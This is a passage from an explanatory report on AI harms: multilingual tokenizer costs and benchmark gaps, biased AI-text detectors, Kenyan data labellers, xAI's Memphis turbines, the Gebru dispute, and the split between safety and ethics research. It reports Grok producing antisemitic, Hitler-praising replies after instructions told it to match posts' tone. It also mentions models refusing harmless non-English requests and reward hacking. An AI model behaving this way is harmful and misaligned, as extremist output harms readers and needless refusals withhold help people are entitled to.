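Journalists' tests like these can't show how often such answers appear, and there were exceptions, such as a search about a Haitian that produced the sensible reply that nationality makes no difference. But the failures are surprising because the searches named the group openly, and models usually answer such requests most carefully. As with the names of dialects, developers may have paid less attention to labels such as "Algerian" and "Roma" than to the racial categories that matter most in American debates.

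### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, can reply publicly to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler, suggested that people with Jewish surnames were behind hatred of white people, and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and temporarily stopped Grok from replying in text.

On 12 July xAI apologised. It blamed a change to the software around the model, which it said had been active for 16 hours. The change had brought back old instructions that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. As a result, Grok answered extremist posts with extremist replies. xAI said it had removed the instructions and redesigned the system to prevent this from happening again.

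If xAI's account is right, a few sentences of instructions were enough to undo much of what post-training does to prevent such output. That cause would be easier to fix than the one at Google, where prejudice in the answers probably came from the training text or web pages rather than from any single sentence. In that case, any organisation that writes its own instructions for a rented model could also cause a similar failure.

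### Why some languages cost more

A chatbot can also give some people worse answers without saying anything offensive. Dialect and accent affect the quality of answers within English, but the differences between languages are larger. English accounts for more than 40% of the pages in Common Crawl, the web archive used in most training collections. Bengali, with well over 200 million speakers, accounts for roughly 0.1%. A model is therefore trained on far fewer examples of Bengali grammar and far fewer facts stated in Bengali.

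Splitting text into tokens adds to the problem. The software usually starts with bytes, the units in which computers store text, and joins the sequences that occur most often in a sample. An English letter takes one byte and a Bengali character takes three, so "home" starts as four bytes and the Bengali word for home, *basa* (বাসা), starts as twelve. "Home" is common enough to become a single token, but *basa* may remain in several pieces if Bengali is rare in the sample.

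When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it published token counts for one short greeting in 20 languages, using its old and new tokenizers. Four of the languages show how much the gap in token counts between languages can change.

| Language | Tokens, old software | Tokens, new software | Ratio to English, old | Ratio to English, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 27 | 24 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Spanish | 29 | 26 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
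| Hindi | 90 | 31 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Telugu | 159 | 45 | 5.9 | 1.9 |

Companies that rent out models usually charge by the token. With the old software, a business in Hyderabad that served its customers in Telugu would have paid nearly six times as much for this greeting as one that used English. Its chatbot would also have been slower and reached the limit on conversation length sooner. With the new software, the business would still pay almost twice as much.

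Splitting text better reduces the cost, but it may not improve accuracy much. In Yang's tests on African American English, feeding models single characters didn't reliably close the gap. Scarce training text is probably the bigger problem, and it's harder to solve.

### Is the gap narrowing?

The performance gap between languages has narrowed a great deal for widely spoken ones. OpenAI tests its models on translations of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 84% in Italian, 73% in Bengali and 62% in Telugu. In 2025, GPT-5 with reasoning scored 91% in Italian and 89% in Bengali, so the gap between Italian and Bengali fell from about 11 percentage points to 2. The comparison is rough, because OpenAI used machine translation for the first test and professional translators for the second. Scores near the top of a test also have less room to differ.

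Scores in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people in West Africa speak, were still well behind. GPT-5 scored 81% in Yoruba with reasoning and 66% without it. A company that turns off reasoning to save money might give its Yoruba-speaking customers many more wrong answers while barely affecting its Italian-speaking customers.

Harder questions produce larger gaps. Xuan and colleagues (2025) translated a more difficult version of the exam into 29 languages for *MMLU-ProX* and found score differences of up to 24.3 percentage points between languages. Those 29 are a small share of the world's roughly 7,000 languages. Languages without a benchmark are likely to have the least training text, and nobody can say with much confidence whether the gap is narrowing for their speakers.

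Safety training can also carry over poorly from one language to another. Developers have written most of their safety examples, and collected most of their ratings, in English and a few other major languages. Outside those languages, models have declined dangerous requests less consistently and sometimes refuse harmless ones. A developer that checks safety only in English can't assume that people using other languages have the same protection.

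### Detectors that accuse non-native writers

Software meant to detect AI-written text may also treat people who write in a second language unfairly. Liang and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of the essays as AI-generated, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector. The same detectors made very few mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds.

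Many detectors of that period relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. It equals e^loss, where loss is what developers reduce in pretraining. If the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gave to the actual words were 10%, the perplexity would be 10. Language models tend to produce likely words, so their text has low perplexity. But people with a smaller English vocabulary also use common words, and the detectors mistook their writing for a model's.

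Liang and colleagues checked this explanation by asking ChatGPT to make the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays more like a native speaker's. The share flagged as AI-generated fell to about 12%. The detectors were therefore more likely to flag students who wrote every word themselves than students who used AI to improve their essays.

The two sets of essays differed in topic and in the writers' ages, so the gap may not be entirely due to language. Newer evidence suggests developers can avoid such a gap. Jiang, Hao and colleagues (2024) built detectors using essays from the GRE, an exam for entry to graduate school, and found no bias against non-native speakers. But they trained and tested their detectors on the same kind of essay, with many examples from non-native writers, and a university that buys a general detector can't assume its supplier did the same.

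Even an unbiased detector can do a lot of damage if a university treats its output as proof. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a university that checked 20,000 honest essays a year would wrongly flag about 200 of them. Students usually have no way to prove they wrote an essay unless they kept their drafts.

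## Harms to data workers and neighbours of data centres

Making a language model also causes harm, much of it to people who gain little from the product. These people include data workers, who read and label violent text so that chatbots won't repeat it, and people who live beside the gas turbines that power data centres.

In *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026) argue that debates about AI's sustainability concentrate on training and running models and overlook the data, whose production shifts risks onto workers in poorer countries.

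Badly paid outsourced work is an old problem, and Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2025) find in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* that firms doing AI data work operate much like older outsourcing businesses such as call centres. The problem still has to do with AI, because AI companies choose what kinds of text the workers read and what to pay the supplier. If a worker can't sleep after labelling insults for a filter, it seems wrong to count only the filter's benefit to users.

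### What data workers do

Data workers label text and images, rate chatbots' answers, clean datasets and check each other's labels. To build a filter for offensive text, a developer defines categories such as hate speech or sexual violence. Workers read passages and choose a category for each one. The developer trains a classifier on the labelled passages, and can use it to block a chatbot's reply before the user sees it or to remove text from the next model's training data.

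The classifier needs examples of the text it is meant to detect, so people have to read and label them. The work also takes judgement. One worker in Kenya asked OpenAI's researchers how to label an explicit story in which a character's consent was unclear, and the surviving documents record no reply.

Developers often buy data work from outsourcing firms. Pidoux and colleagues mapped 17 such firms, which operate in 43 African countries and mainly serve North American and European clients. The map's staff numbers are unreliable, since it lists one firm as having three million employees. Other workers find small tasks on websites such as Appen and ClickWorker, where they count as independent suppliers, according to *Data Work in Egypt* (2026). These websites use algorithms to manage workers, whereas outsourcing firms use human managers.

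Violent text ends up with low-paid people mainly because companies often choose locations for their low labour costs, not because the work needs no education. All five union members who helped to write Pidoux and colleagues' paper have university degrees. Wilson and colleagues cite an unemployment rate of 67% among Kenyans aged 15 to 34, and people with so few other options can't easily refuse a task or ask for more money.

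### OpenAI's contracts in Nairobi

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, an investigation by Perrigo (2023) for TIME magazine, made this work widely known. Perrigo interviewed four workers and read hundreds of pages of internal documents, including payslips. In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts, worth about $200,000 in total, with Sama, a San Francisco company that employs people in Kenya. About three dozen workers labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Sama disputed several of the findings.

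| | Workers and documents | Sama |
|---|---|---|
| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2.00 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and for some only in groups | Individual and group sessions at any time |

The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. If they averaged 200 words, a worker who read 150 in a shift would read 30,000 words, or roughly 100 pages of a book. Sama's figure of 70 passages would come to 14,000 words. All four workers said the job had scarred them mentally, and one described recurring visions after reading about the sexual abuse of an animal in front of a child.

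OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour, six to nine times what the workers took home. Sama said this rate also covered infrastructure, benefits, quality checkers and team leaders, so the ratio doesn't show how much profit it made. Kenya had no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour. Junior labellers earned $1.32 to $1.44 an hour after tax. If the receptionist's minimum is a pre-tax figure, the shortfall was smaller than the difference between these amounts.

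OpenAI said that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material. Each company could therefore say the other was responsible, which is a common problem with outsourcing.

Sama ended the work eight months early, in 2022. It had begun collecting images for OpenAI in a separate project, and said it stopped because OpenAI's later instructions covered some illegal categories. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted images of child sexual abuse. Four employees told Perrigo that their managers instead blamed bad publicity about Sama's moderation work for Facebook.

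### Pay and stress in newer surveys

Wilson and colleagues surveyed 134 Kenyan data workers in December 2025. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, compared with a national average of $540. Sixty said they saw graphic content every day, and another 25 every other day. Workers with more exposure didn't consistently earn more, even among those with similar hours and experience. By contrast, Sama had paid the labellers on OpenAI's project a bonus of about $70 a month for explicit material, on top of a basic salary of $170.

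Pidoux and colleagues received 81 responses, mostly from Kenya. Of the 58 people who answered the question on pay, 34 earned $251 to $500 a month and 13 earned less. Among the 63 who answered a question about problems at work, 54 reported high emotional stress, 52 feared reprisals for speaking up, and 47 said they lacked psychological support. Short contracts add to the fear, because a company can get rid of a critic by waiting a few months for the contract to end. Fifteen of 63 people had contracts of under three months, and seven had no contract.

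The two surveys are less independent than they look, because Mophat Okinyi, a former Sama worker who now organises data workers, co-wrote both, and both recruited through workers' organisations. Recruiting this way probably reached people who wouldn't have trusted an ordinary researcher, but it may also have attracted those with the most to complain about. In Pidoux and colleagues' survey, 67 of the 81 respondents were unemployed, and nearly all had been content moderators, who review posts on social networks. The surveys are good evidence that these conditions exist at several companies, but they can't reliably show how common the conditions are among all data workers.

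Workers' reports of who employed them may also be inaccurate. In Wilson and colleagues' survey, 51 people said they had worked directly for OpenAI. Some may have worked on its projects through a contractor, since several people in the other survey named both Facebook and an outsourcing firm for what was probably the same job.

Data workers in the United States are also poorly paid. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Google workers' union AWU-CWA and the campaign group TechEquity, covers 160 of them. Their median pay was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year, and a quarter relied on public assistance. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for waiting. They earned several times as much per hour as the Kenyan workers, but their living costs were also much higher.

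### Unions and lawsuits

In May 2023, 150 African workers voted to form the African Content Moderators Union, TIME reported. That July, four people who had worked on ChatGPT petitioned Kenya's parliament. A second Kenyan group, the Data Labelers Association, wants better pay and mental health care, and an end to strict confidentiality agreements. In *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026), the association's secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, describes spending eight hours a day labelling pornography, then working a second job posing as an AI companion in sexual chats. He developed insomnia and post-traumatic stress disorder.

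The main lawsuits concern social media moderation, which exposes people to similar material but isn't always done to train AI. Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* that thirty former moderators are suing Meta, which owns Facebook, and Sama for 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, or 120 million per moderator. Ngugi (2026) shows in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* that the dispute over moderators' mental health was still going on in November.

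allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the French union CGT and two Kenyan organisations served formal notice on Teleperformance, a French outsourcing company, in September 2026. They accuse its Kenyan subsidiary of violating employees' fundamental rights.

A separate Kenyan ruling may help more people than any of these cases. Omelo and Nyarianya report in *COTU hails landmark court ruling protecting outsourced workers* that it gave outsourced workers the right to join unions and benefit from collective agreements. The ruling wasn't specifically about data work, and it may do little for people who take tasks from websites as independent suppliers.

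### Would the workers be better off without the jobs?

Sama's managers told the labellers that the company was ending the OpenAI work to protect them. One labeller replied that "for us, it was a way to provide for our families". Most moved to lower-paid projects without the bonus, and others lost their jobs. In April 2026 Sama announced 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after losing a contract with Meta, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Many of these people would probably have been unemployed without this work, so the national average wage is a poor guide to what they would otherwise earn.

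This is a strong argument against boycotting data work, but a weak defence of its conditions. A job can improve someone's income while damaging their health, and under Feinberg's distinction between harming and wronging, an employer can treat workers unjustly even if the job leaves them better off overall. The workers could also have had the same job with fewer passages, regular counselling and better pay.

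Such a job wouldn't have cost OpenAI much. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 pays for 16,000 hours of work. An extra $2 an hour would have cost $32,000 before taxes and overheads. By Perrigo's figures, it would have at least doubled the take-home pay of everyone on the project. OpenAI was reportedly discussing a valuation of $29 billion when the investigation appeared. Pidoux and colleagues cite research suggesting that conditions at outsourcing firms can improve when clients demand it.

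The evidence on pay is fairly solid because it includes payslips as well as surveys. The evidence on mental health consists mainly of workers' own accounts. These accounts are consistent with earlier studies of social media moderators, which found high stress and symptoms like those of post-traumatic stress disorder. But neither Kenyan survey compared the workers with similar people in other jobs, so the surveys cannot establish how much illness the labelling caused.

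### The turbines near Boxtown

Data centres need a lot of electricity, and their worldwide demand rose by 27% between 2022 and 2024, according to figures that Wilson and colleagues cite. Because a large new grid connection can take years, some companies generate their own power with gas turbines. The exhaust mainly affects people nearby, whereas the carbon emissions from powering data centres affect everyone.

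In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened a data centre called Colossus in an old factory in Memphis, Tennessee. The site is near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood that formerly enslaved people founded after the Civil War. The area already had an oil refinery, a steelworks and a gas-fired power station.

Gas turbines burn fuel at temperatures high enough to make nitrogen and oxygen in the air combine into nitrogen oxides. These irritate the lungs and, in sunlight, help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. Operators can remove much of the nitrogen oxide with a catalyst, and regulators use air permits to require this.

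In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal charity, published aerial photographs of 35 turbines at the site, none of which had a permit. County officials had treated them as temporary equipment that needed no permit for its first 364 days. In June the NAACP, the American civil rights organisation, gave notice that it would sue. The county issued a permit for 15 turbines in July.

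Air measurements have not settled the argument. The city of Memphis tested the air on two days in June 2025 and reported no dangerous levels of the pollutants it tested for. The law center objected that the city had not tested for ozone. Two days of testing also can't show what residents breathe over a year, as wind and weather change. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found from satellite data that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site were 79% higher than before xAI arrived. But a peak can reflect a few unusual days, satellites measure a whole column of air rather than the air at street level, and the area has other sources of the gas.

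### The NAACP's lawsuit in Mississippi

The court case concerns newer turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line, which power Colossus 2, xAI's second Memphis data centre. The NAACP sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI and a subsidiary had installed turbines there without permits between August and December 2025. By April there were at least 27, according to the complaint, with a combined capacity of at least 495 megawatts. In its defence, xAI cites a July 2025 statement from Mississippi's regulator that the turbines were exempt because each sat on a trailer and would stay for less than a year (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*).

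On 30 October, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's request to dismiss the case. She agreed that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view but held that the court didn't have to follow that view. She also held that the turbines were not "mobile sources" under the rules that apply in Mississippi, and rejected the argument that the Constitution forbids private groups from suing under the Clean Air Act.

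The federal government has sided with xAI. In June, the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case (Moon, 2026, *Justice Department backs xAI in NAACP lawsuit over data center pollution*). On 19 October, Brown let the department join the case but refused to let it end the case on its own, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). The department has also filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department has the power to do so (Moltzen, 2026, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*). xAI has asked an appeals court to pause the case, arguing that the military relies on its model Grok for targeting, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026).

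The October ruling lets the case continue but does not decide whether xAI broke the law. If xAI loses, the court could impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, or almost $25 million for a violation lasting 200 days.

### Emissions and what people breathe

The NAACP says the Southaven turbines could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. A Tom's Hardware headline, *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*, gives the alleged amount as more than 5,000 tons, along with 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer. The figures may refer to different numbers of turbines or hours of use, and they don't measure the air outside people's homes or any illness.

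Boxtown is the clearer example of a burden on Black residents, since Southaven is more racially mixed. Even in Boxtown, there is better evidence of unequal risk than of measured injury. The turbines add a known pollutant to a neighbourhood that already had several sources of it, but showing how much worse the air became would require running monitors upwind and downwind of the site for months.

xAI's data centre also benefits Memphis. The city collects tax from xAI and has promised some of it to nearby neighbourhoods, and the old factory might otherwise have stayed empty or housed another polluter. But Memphis could have had the same data centre and taxes if xAI had used grid power or fitted catalysts to every turbine from the start. In Southaven, the NAACP is asking the court to order pollution controls.

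## Who studies these harms

A journalist, a legal charity and data workers themselves supplied much of the evidence about Nairobi and Memphis. Economists, doctors and computer scientists ran most of the audits of hiring and medical advice. Many of these people belong to the AI ethics community, which studies fairness, accountability and the social effects of AI in use. A different community, AI safety, works on keeping increasingly capable AI under control and preventing catastrophe.

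### Conferences, clinics and newsrooms

AI ethics has two main conferences, FAccT (on fairness, accountability and transparency) and AIES (on AI, ethics and society), which both began in 2018. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) counted 890 FAccT papers and 583 AIES papers from 2020 to 2025. Both conferences publish experiments as well as interviews, legal analysis and philosophical arguments.

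Researchers in language technology have their own, much larger conferences. Roytburg and Miller found 2,156 papers on AI ethics or AI safety at these conferences, which was only 4% of the language papers they collected but more than the 1,349 they found at FAccT and AIES. These researchers mainly want evidence they can compute, such as a model's scores on matched sentences or the share of a dialect in its training text. They produce datasets, tests and methods for reducing bias. Universities, public grants and technology companies pay for the work.

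Most of the economists and clinicians who study these harms work at universities and hospitals, and they usually publish in journals. They prefer controlled comparisons that produce an estimate, such as a gap in callback rates, with a margin of error. Clinicians can also check a model's advice against an experienced doctor's answer or what later happened to the patient, a benchmark that hiring audits usually lack.

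Reporters, who are funded by subscriptions, advertising and donations, look for documents and witnesses. This evidence rarely shows how common a problem is, but publishing it can get a quick response. Perrigo's investigation in Nairobi led OpenAI and its supplier to respond publicly, and Google began changing its search summaries within days of the first reports.

Teams inside AI companies can see training data and unreleased models that outsiders can't, but their employers decide what they may publish. The linguist Emily Bender said in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) that many of the top experts in AI ethics work at large technology companies because the money is there. She thought this had helped in many ways, but that the incentives might not be the best for science.

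### The dispute at Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team of about 12 people. She was already well known for research showing that facial recognition worked less well on women and people of colour. She then wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models, with Bender and others. Google's search engine relied on one such model, BERT.

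Google told the authors to withdraw the paper, and on 2 December Gebru announced that the company had forced her out. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published an email from each side.

Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, wrote that the company required two weeks to review a paper. He said the authors had shared this one a day before its deadline and submitted it without waiting for comments. The reviewers then decided that it ignored too much relevant research, including work on making models more efficient and less biased. According to Dean, Gebru replied that she would leave unless Google met several conditions, including naming everyone the managers had consulted. Dean said that Google had accepted her resignation.

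Gebru wrote in her email that she had told Google's public relations and policy staff about the paper before writing it, and had sent a draft to more than 30 researchers. For two months, she said, the policy staff only asked for updates. Then, a week before Thanksgiving, a senior manager told her to withdraw the paper by 27 November. Her own manager could read her the criticisms from a confidential document, but she wasn't allowed to know who had written them.

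She told MIT Technology Review that she spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page response. Megan Kacholia, a vice-president, answered by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the authors' names.

Gebru agreed that she had set conditions and offered to "work on a last date" if Google refused them, according to The Next Web. But she denied resigning, and said Google had fired her over the email to colleagues that Platformer published. In it she urged them to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody held managers accountable for results. Google reportedly considered the email "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

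Both accounts of the review may be accurate. Gebru could have warned the policy staff months earlier and still sent the finished paper for formal approval a day before the deadline. Dean's criticism of the paper's scholarship is harder to accept as a reason for withdrawing it. The draft had 128 references and mentioned some of the research on efficiency and bias, though it argued that those efforts weren't enough. Authors can normally add missing references, and Gebru had asked what changes Google wanted. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said the company had always checked his papers for sensitive information but never for the quality of the literature review.

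"Resignation" is also misleading. Gebru had said she might leave, but she wanted to negotiate a date after her holiday. Google chose the date itself and closed her account while she was away.

By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called her dismissal "unprecedented research censorship". SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised for the doubts her departure had caused. Dean later apologised for how he had handled her departure. Google also promised to judge executives partly on diversity goals, according to NDTV.

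"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared at FAccT in 2021 despite the order to withdraw it, and became one of the best-known papers in the field. Emily Bender, who co-wrote it, worried more about the research that other people might now avoid. Unlike withdrawn papers, which leave some record, the studies that company researchers decide not to begin can't be counted.

Gebru told MIT Technology Review that ethics researchers at companies needed legal protection, including for whistleblowers, and that governments needed to oversee the companies. She also wanted much more research that didn't depend on companies or the military.

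### DAIR, AI Now and Black in AI

On 2 December 2021, exactly a year after her announcement, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021) describes its aim as research rooted in people's communities and experience, free from the influence of large technology companies. DAIR therefore treats what people know about their own lives as evidence, alongside data.

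One of DAIR's first projects used AI and aerial images to study how apartheid still affects land use in South Africa. In one region with many poor residents, most of the vacant land became wealthy housing between 2011 and 2017, according to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR, an AI ethics group* (2021). DAIR has since worked on data that marginalised groups can use to argue for change, ways of doing research without exploiting people, and designs for different kinds of technology.

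In September 2026 Gebru received the Right Livelihood Award, an international prize that a Stockholm foundation has given since 1980. Right Livelihood's *2026 Announcement* (2026) praised her "for challenging concentrated power in artificial intelligence". She was one of four recipients chosen from 200 nominations, according to ABC News' *Right Livelihood Award honors women taking on autocrats, discrimination and unchecked AI* (2026). The prize is for contributions to a more just and peaceful world, so it is better evidence of Gebru's public influence than of the accuracy of any particular paper. The day after the award, she criticised AI companies' wish to regulate themselves, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026).

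The AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford co-founded, focuses on policy. It studies the companies that build AI as well as their products, and its staff write for lawmakers and the general public. AI Now Institute (2026) lists an essay by its journalist in residence, Brian Merchant, and contributions to a newspaper discussion about rules for AI companies.

Black in AI, which Gebru co-founded in 2016, works to get more Black people into the field. In 2022 the group received $300,000 to help develop a new network of Black scholars and engineers, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022). At a Black in AI workshop in 2017, Dean and another Google manager, Samy Bengio, encouraged Gebru to join the company. She says she became the first Black woman to work there as a research scientist.

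### Who pays

DAIR started with $3.7 million from foundations. The Ford Foundation awarded it a further $1.25 million for January 2025 to September 2026 (*General Support*), and the MacArthur Foundation awarded it $800,000 over 22 months, beginning in 2025 (*The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*). Spread evenly over their terms, these two grants come to about $1.15 million a year.

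The AI Now Institute also relies on foundations and says it accepts no money from corporate donors. The Ford Foundation gave it $1,015,000 for the year from September 2025 (*General support and project support for institutional strengthening*) and another $367,500 for the year from November (*General support for research on diagnosing the harms*). Ford is also paying $710,144 over two years to the Algorithmic Justice League, which publicises the risks of AI through research and art (*Core support for the Algorithmic Justice League*).

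Those four Ford grants total about $3.3 million. Refusing corporate money protects an institute from the companies it studies, but leaves it exposed if one foundation changes its priorities. Gebru recognised this problem by 2021, when she wrote that the technology leaders who push out people like her also "control big philanthropy". DAIR planned to earn some of its income from consulting, but that can create a similar problem if the clients are companies that DAIR might need to criticise.

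Several foundations have tried to spread support more widely. Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations, announced more than $18 million in grants in 2026, including $500,000 for AI Now, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. In 2025 the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave the American Civil Liberties Union's foundation $500,000 for work that included testing for discrimination online. In Europe, 17 funders together supported 60 organisations and 14 fellows that year, according to the European AI & Society Fund's *Annual report 2025*. Much of this money pays for lawsuits, campaigns and policy work rather than for measuring bias.

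American government support for this research has become less dependable. In April 2025 the National Science Foundation announced that it had ended grants that didn't match its priorities, including grants on diversity and misinformation. A month earlier, the National Institute of Standards and Technology had removed "AI fairness" and "AI safety" from the skills it wanted in outside researchers who worked with its AI Safety Institute. Neither agency gave a figure for research on biased AI, so the size of the loss is unclear.

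AI safety also relies heavily on a few funding sources, mainly AI companies, governments and a small number of wealthy donors. One of the largest donors, Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving), said in February 2025 that it planned to spend about $40 million on technical safety research over five months. That is more than twice the Humanity AI grants. But the two sums fund different kinds of work, and neither is close to its community's total funding, so they don't show which community has more money.

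### Two ideas of what goes wrong

Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned their concern about losing control of AI into technical questions. These include how people can supervise a system whose work they can't fully check, and how to prevent "reward hacking", when a system scores well without doing what its developers wanted. Many safety researchers trained in machine learning. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, has also influenced the field.

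AI ethics draws on the social sciences, law and philosophy as well as computer science. When Gebru's team at Google advertised for social scientists, it received 300 applications and read them by hand so that recruiters wouldn't screen out particular groups. Ethics researchers often attribute a system's harms to the society that produced it, so they look for remedies in regulation and in giving affected people a say, as well as in better software.

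Suppose the letting agency's chatbot ranks people with certain names lower. A safety researcher might suspect that the developer rewarded the chatbot for pleasing landlords instead of choosing fairly, and might examine its activations or try to provoke worse behaviour. An ethics researcher might ask why the agency let software rank tenants at all, who chose the income requirement, and how a rejected applicant could appeal. Either could discover the bias against those names. The safety researcher would be more likely to find the fault inside the model, and the ethics researcher would be more likely to notice that the income requirement still excluded people after the fault was fixed.

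Many researchers don't fit these tendencies. Karvonen and Marks used a method popular in AI safety to reduce racial gaps in hiring decisions. Gebru told MIT Technology Review that good ethics work should anticipate harm, not only react to it. Safety researchers test current models as well as plan for future ones.

### Measuring the divide

Roytburg and Miller studied how often the AI safety and AI ethics communities work together. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language technology, ethics and security. They kept the papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords, then used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to discard those mainly about other topics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

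Researchers sorted papers by keyword, classing a paper as safety if all its matches came from the safety list and as ethics if all came from the ethics list. They counted 2,874 safety papers and 2,959 ethics papers. Only 609 papers, or 9.5%, matched both lists.

The researchers then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, linking any two who had written together. They report that 83.1% of the links joined authors from the same community. The figure was 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors.

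These percentages seem inconsistent, because the overall figure is higher than both of the others. They fit together if each calculation leaves out authors who had worked on both subjects. For every 100 links between a safety author and an ethics author, the separate figures imply about 277 links between safety authors and 214 between ethics authors. The overall share is then:

(277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 491 / 591 ≈ 83.1%

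The excluded authors made up 51% of the network, so the 83.1% figure describes the people whose papers all fell on one side well, but not everyone who studies these subjects. It still shows a large preference, because only about half of the links would have stayed within one community if authors on the two sides had chosen partners without regard to subject.

Roytburg and Miller also looked for people who connect the communities. If Ana has written with Ben, and Ben with Chloe, the shortest path from Ana to Chloe has two steps and passes through Ben. The researchers found the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors and counted how many passed through the best-connected people. To see what would happen by chance, they kept the same network but randomly reassigned the labels "safety" and "ethics".

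| Measure | Real labels | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Paths between communities that pass through the top 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| Paths between communities that pass through the top 5% of authors | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

The study's abstract attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, but the detailed results give that figure for authors. The figure was less than two percentage points higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones, which makes it much less striking. A few prolific people hold most research networks together, so removing them would damage the connections between almost any two groups.

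The last row is better evidence of a divide, because authors from different communities were harder to connect than chance would predict. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors were connected within five steps, compared with 23.6% of pairs of safety authors. The share for ethics pairs was also lower than the share for pairs of one safety author and one ethics author, so ethics researchers seem to work in many small groups that are also separate from one another.

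The keywords are a weakness throughout the study because they don't reliably separate the safety and ethics communities. The safety list includes "human feedback", "explainability" and "testing", while the ethics list includes "copyright", "misinformation" and "transparency". A paper on using human feedback to reduce racism in chatbots could match both lists, even if it wasn't concerned with catastrophic risk. Two people checked a sample of Gemini's decisions about which papers were relevant and agreed with nearly all of them, but they didn't check whether the keywords had put papers in the right community.

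Roytburg and Miller used conference papers and left out preprints, which researchers post online before or without formal review, because many preprints later appear at conferences and would be counted twice. They also left out journals and company reports. Their network therefore misses much of the safety research from AI companies and most audits by economists and doctors. It also can't show whether researchers read and use each other's work without writing papers together.

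Roytburg and Miller want AI ethics and safety researchers to share conference sessions and tests. One test might require a model to resist attempts to bypass its safeguards while treating different groups fairly. They also suggest that ethics researchers use safety researchers' tools for looking inside models, and that safety researchers learn from ethics researchers how to involve the public in deciding which values a model should follow.

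## Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Many AI ethics researchers think that warnings about AI catastrophe draw attention away from discrimination, badly paid data work and pollution. The usual reply is that people can worry about both. The two sides often argue about different things, because "distraction" can refer to four claims. The warnings might make the public care less about present harms, take money and researchers away from work on them, or lead legislators to regulate the wrong AI. Companies might also promote the warnings to avoid responsibility for their products.

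All four claims could be true or false, however likely AI catastrophe is. But people's views of the risk affect how they describe the same facts. Someone who thinks extinction is a fantasy will see a conference about it as a waste, while someone who puts the chance at one in ten will see the same conference as overdue.

### The open letters of 2023

In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, asked companies to stop training AI models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders signed the letter, according to Goudarzi (2023).

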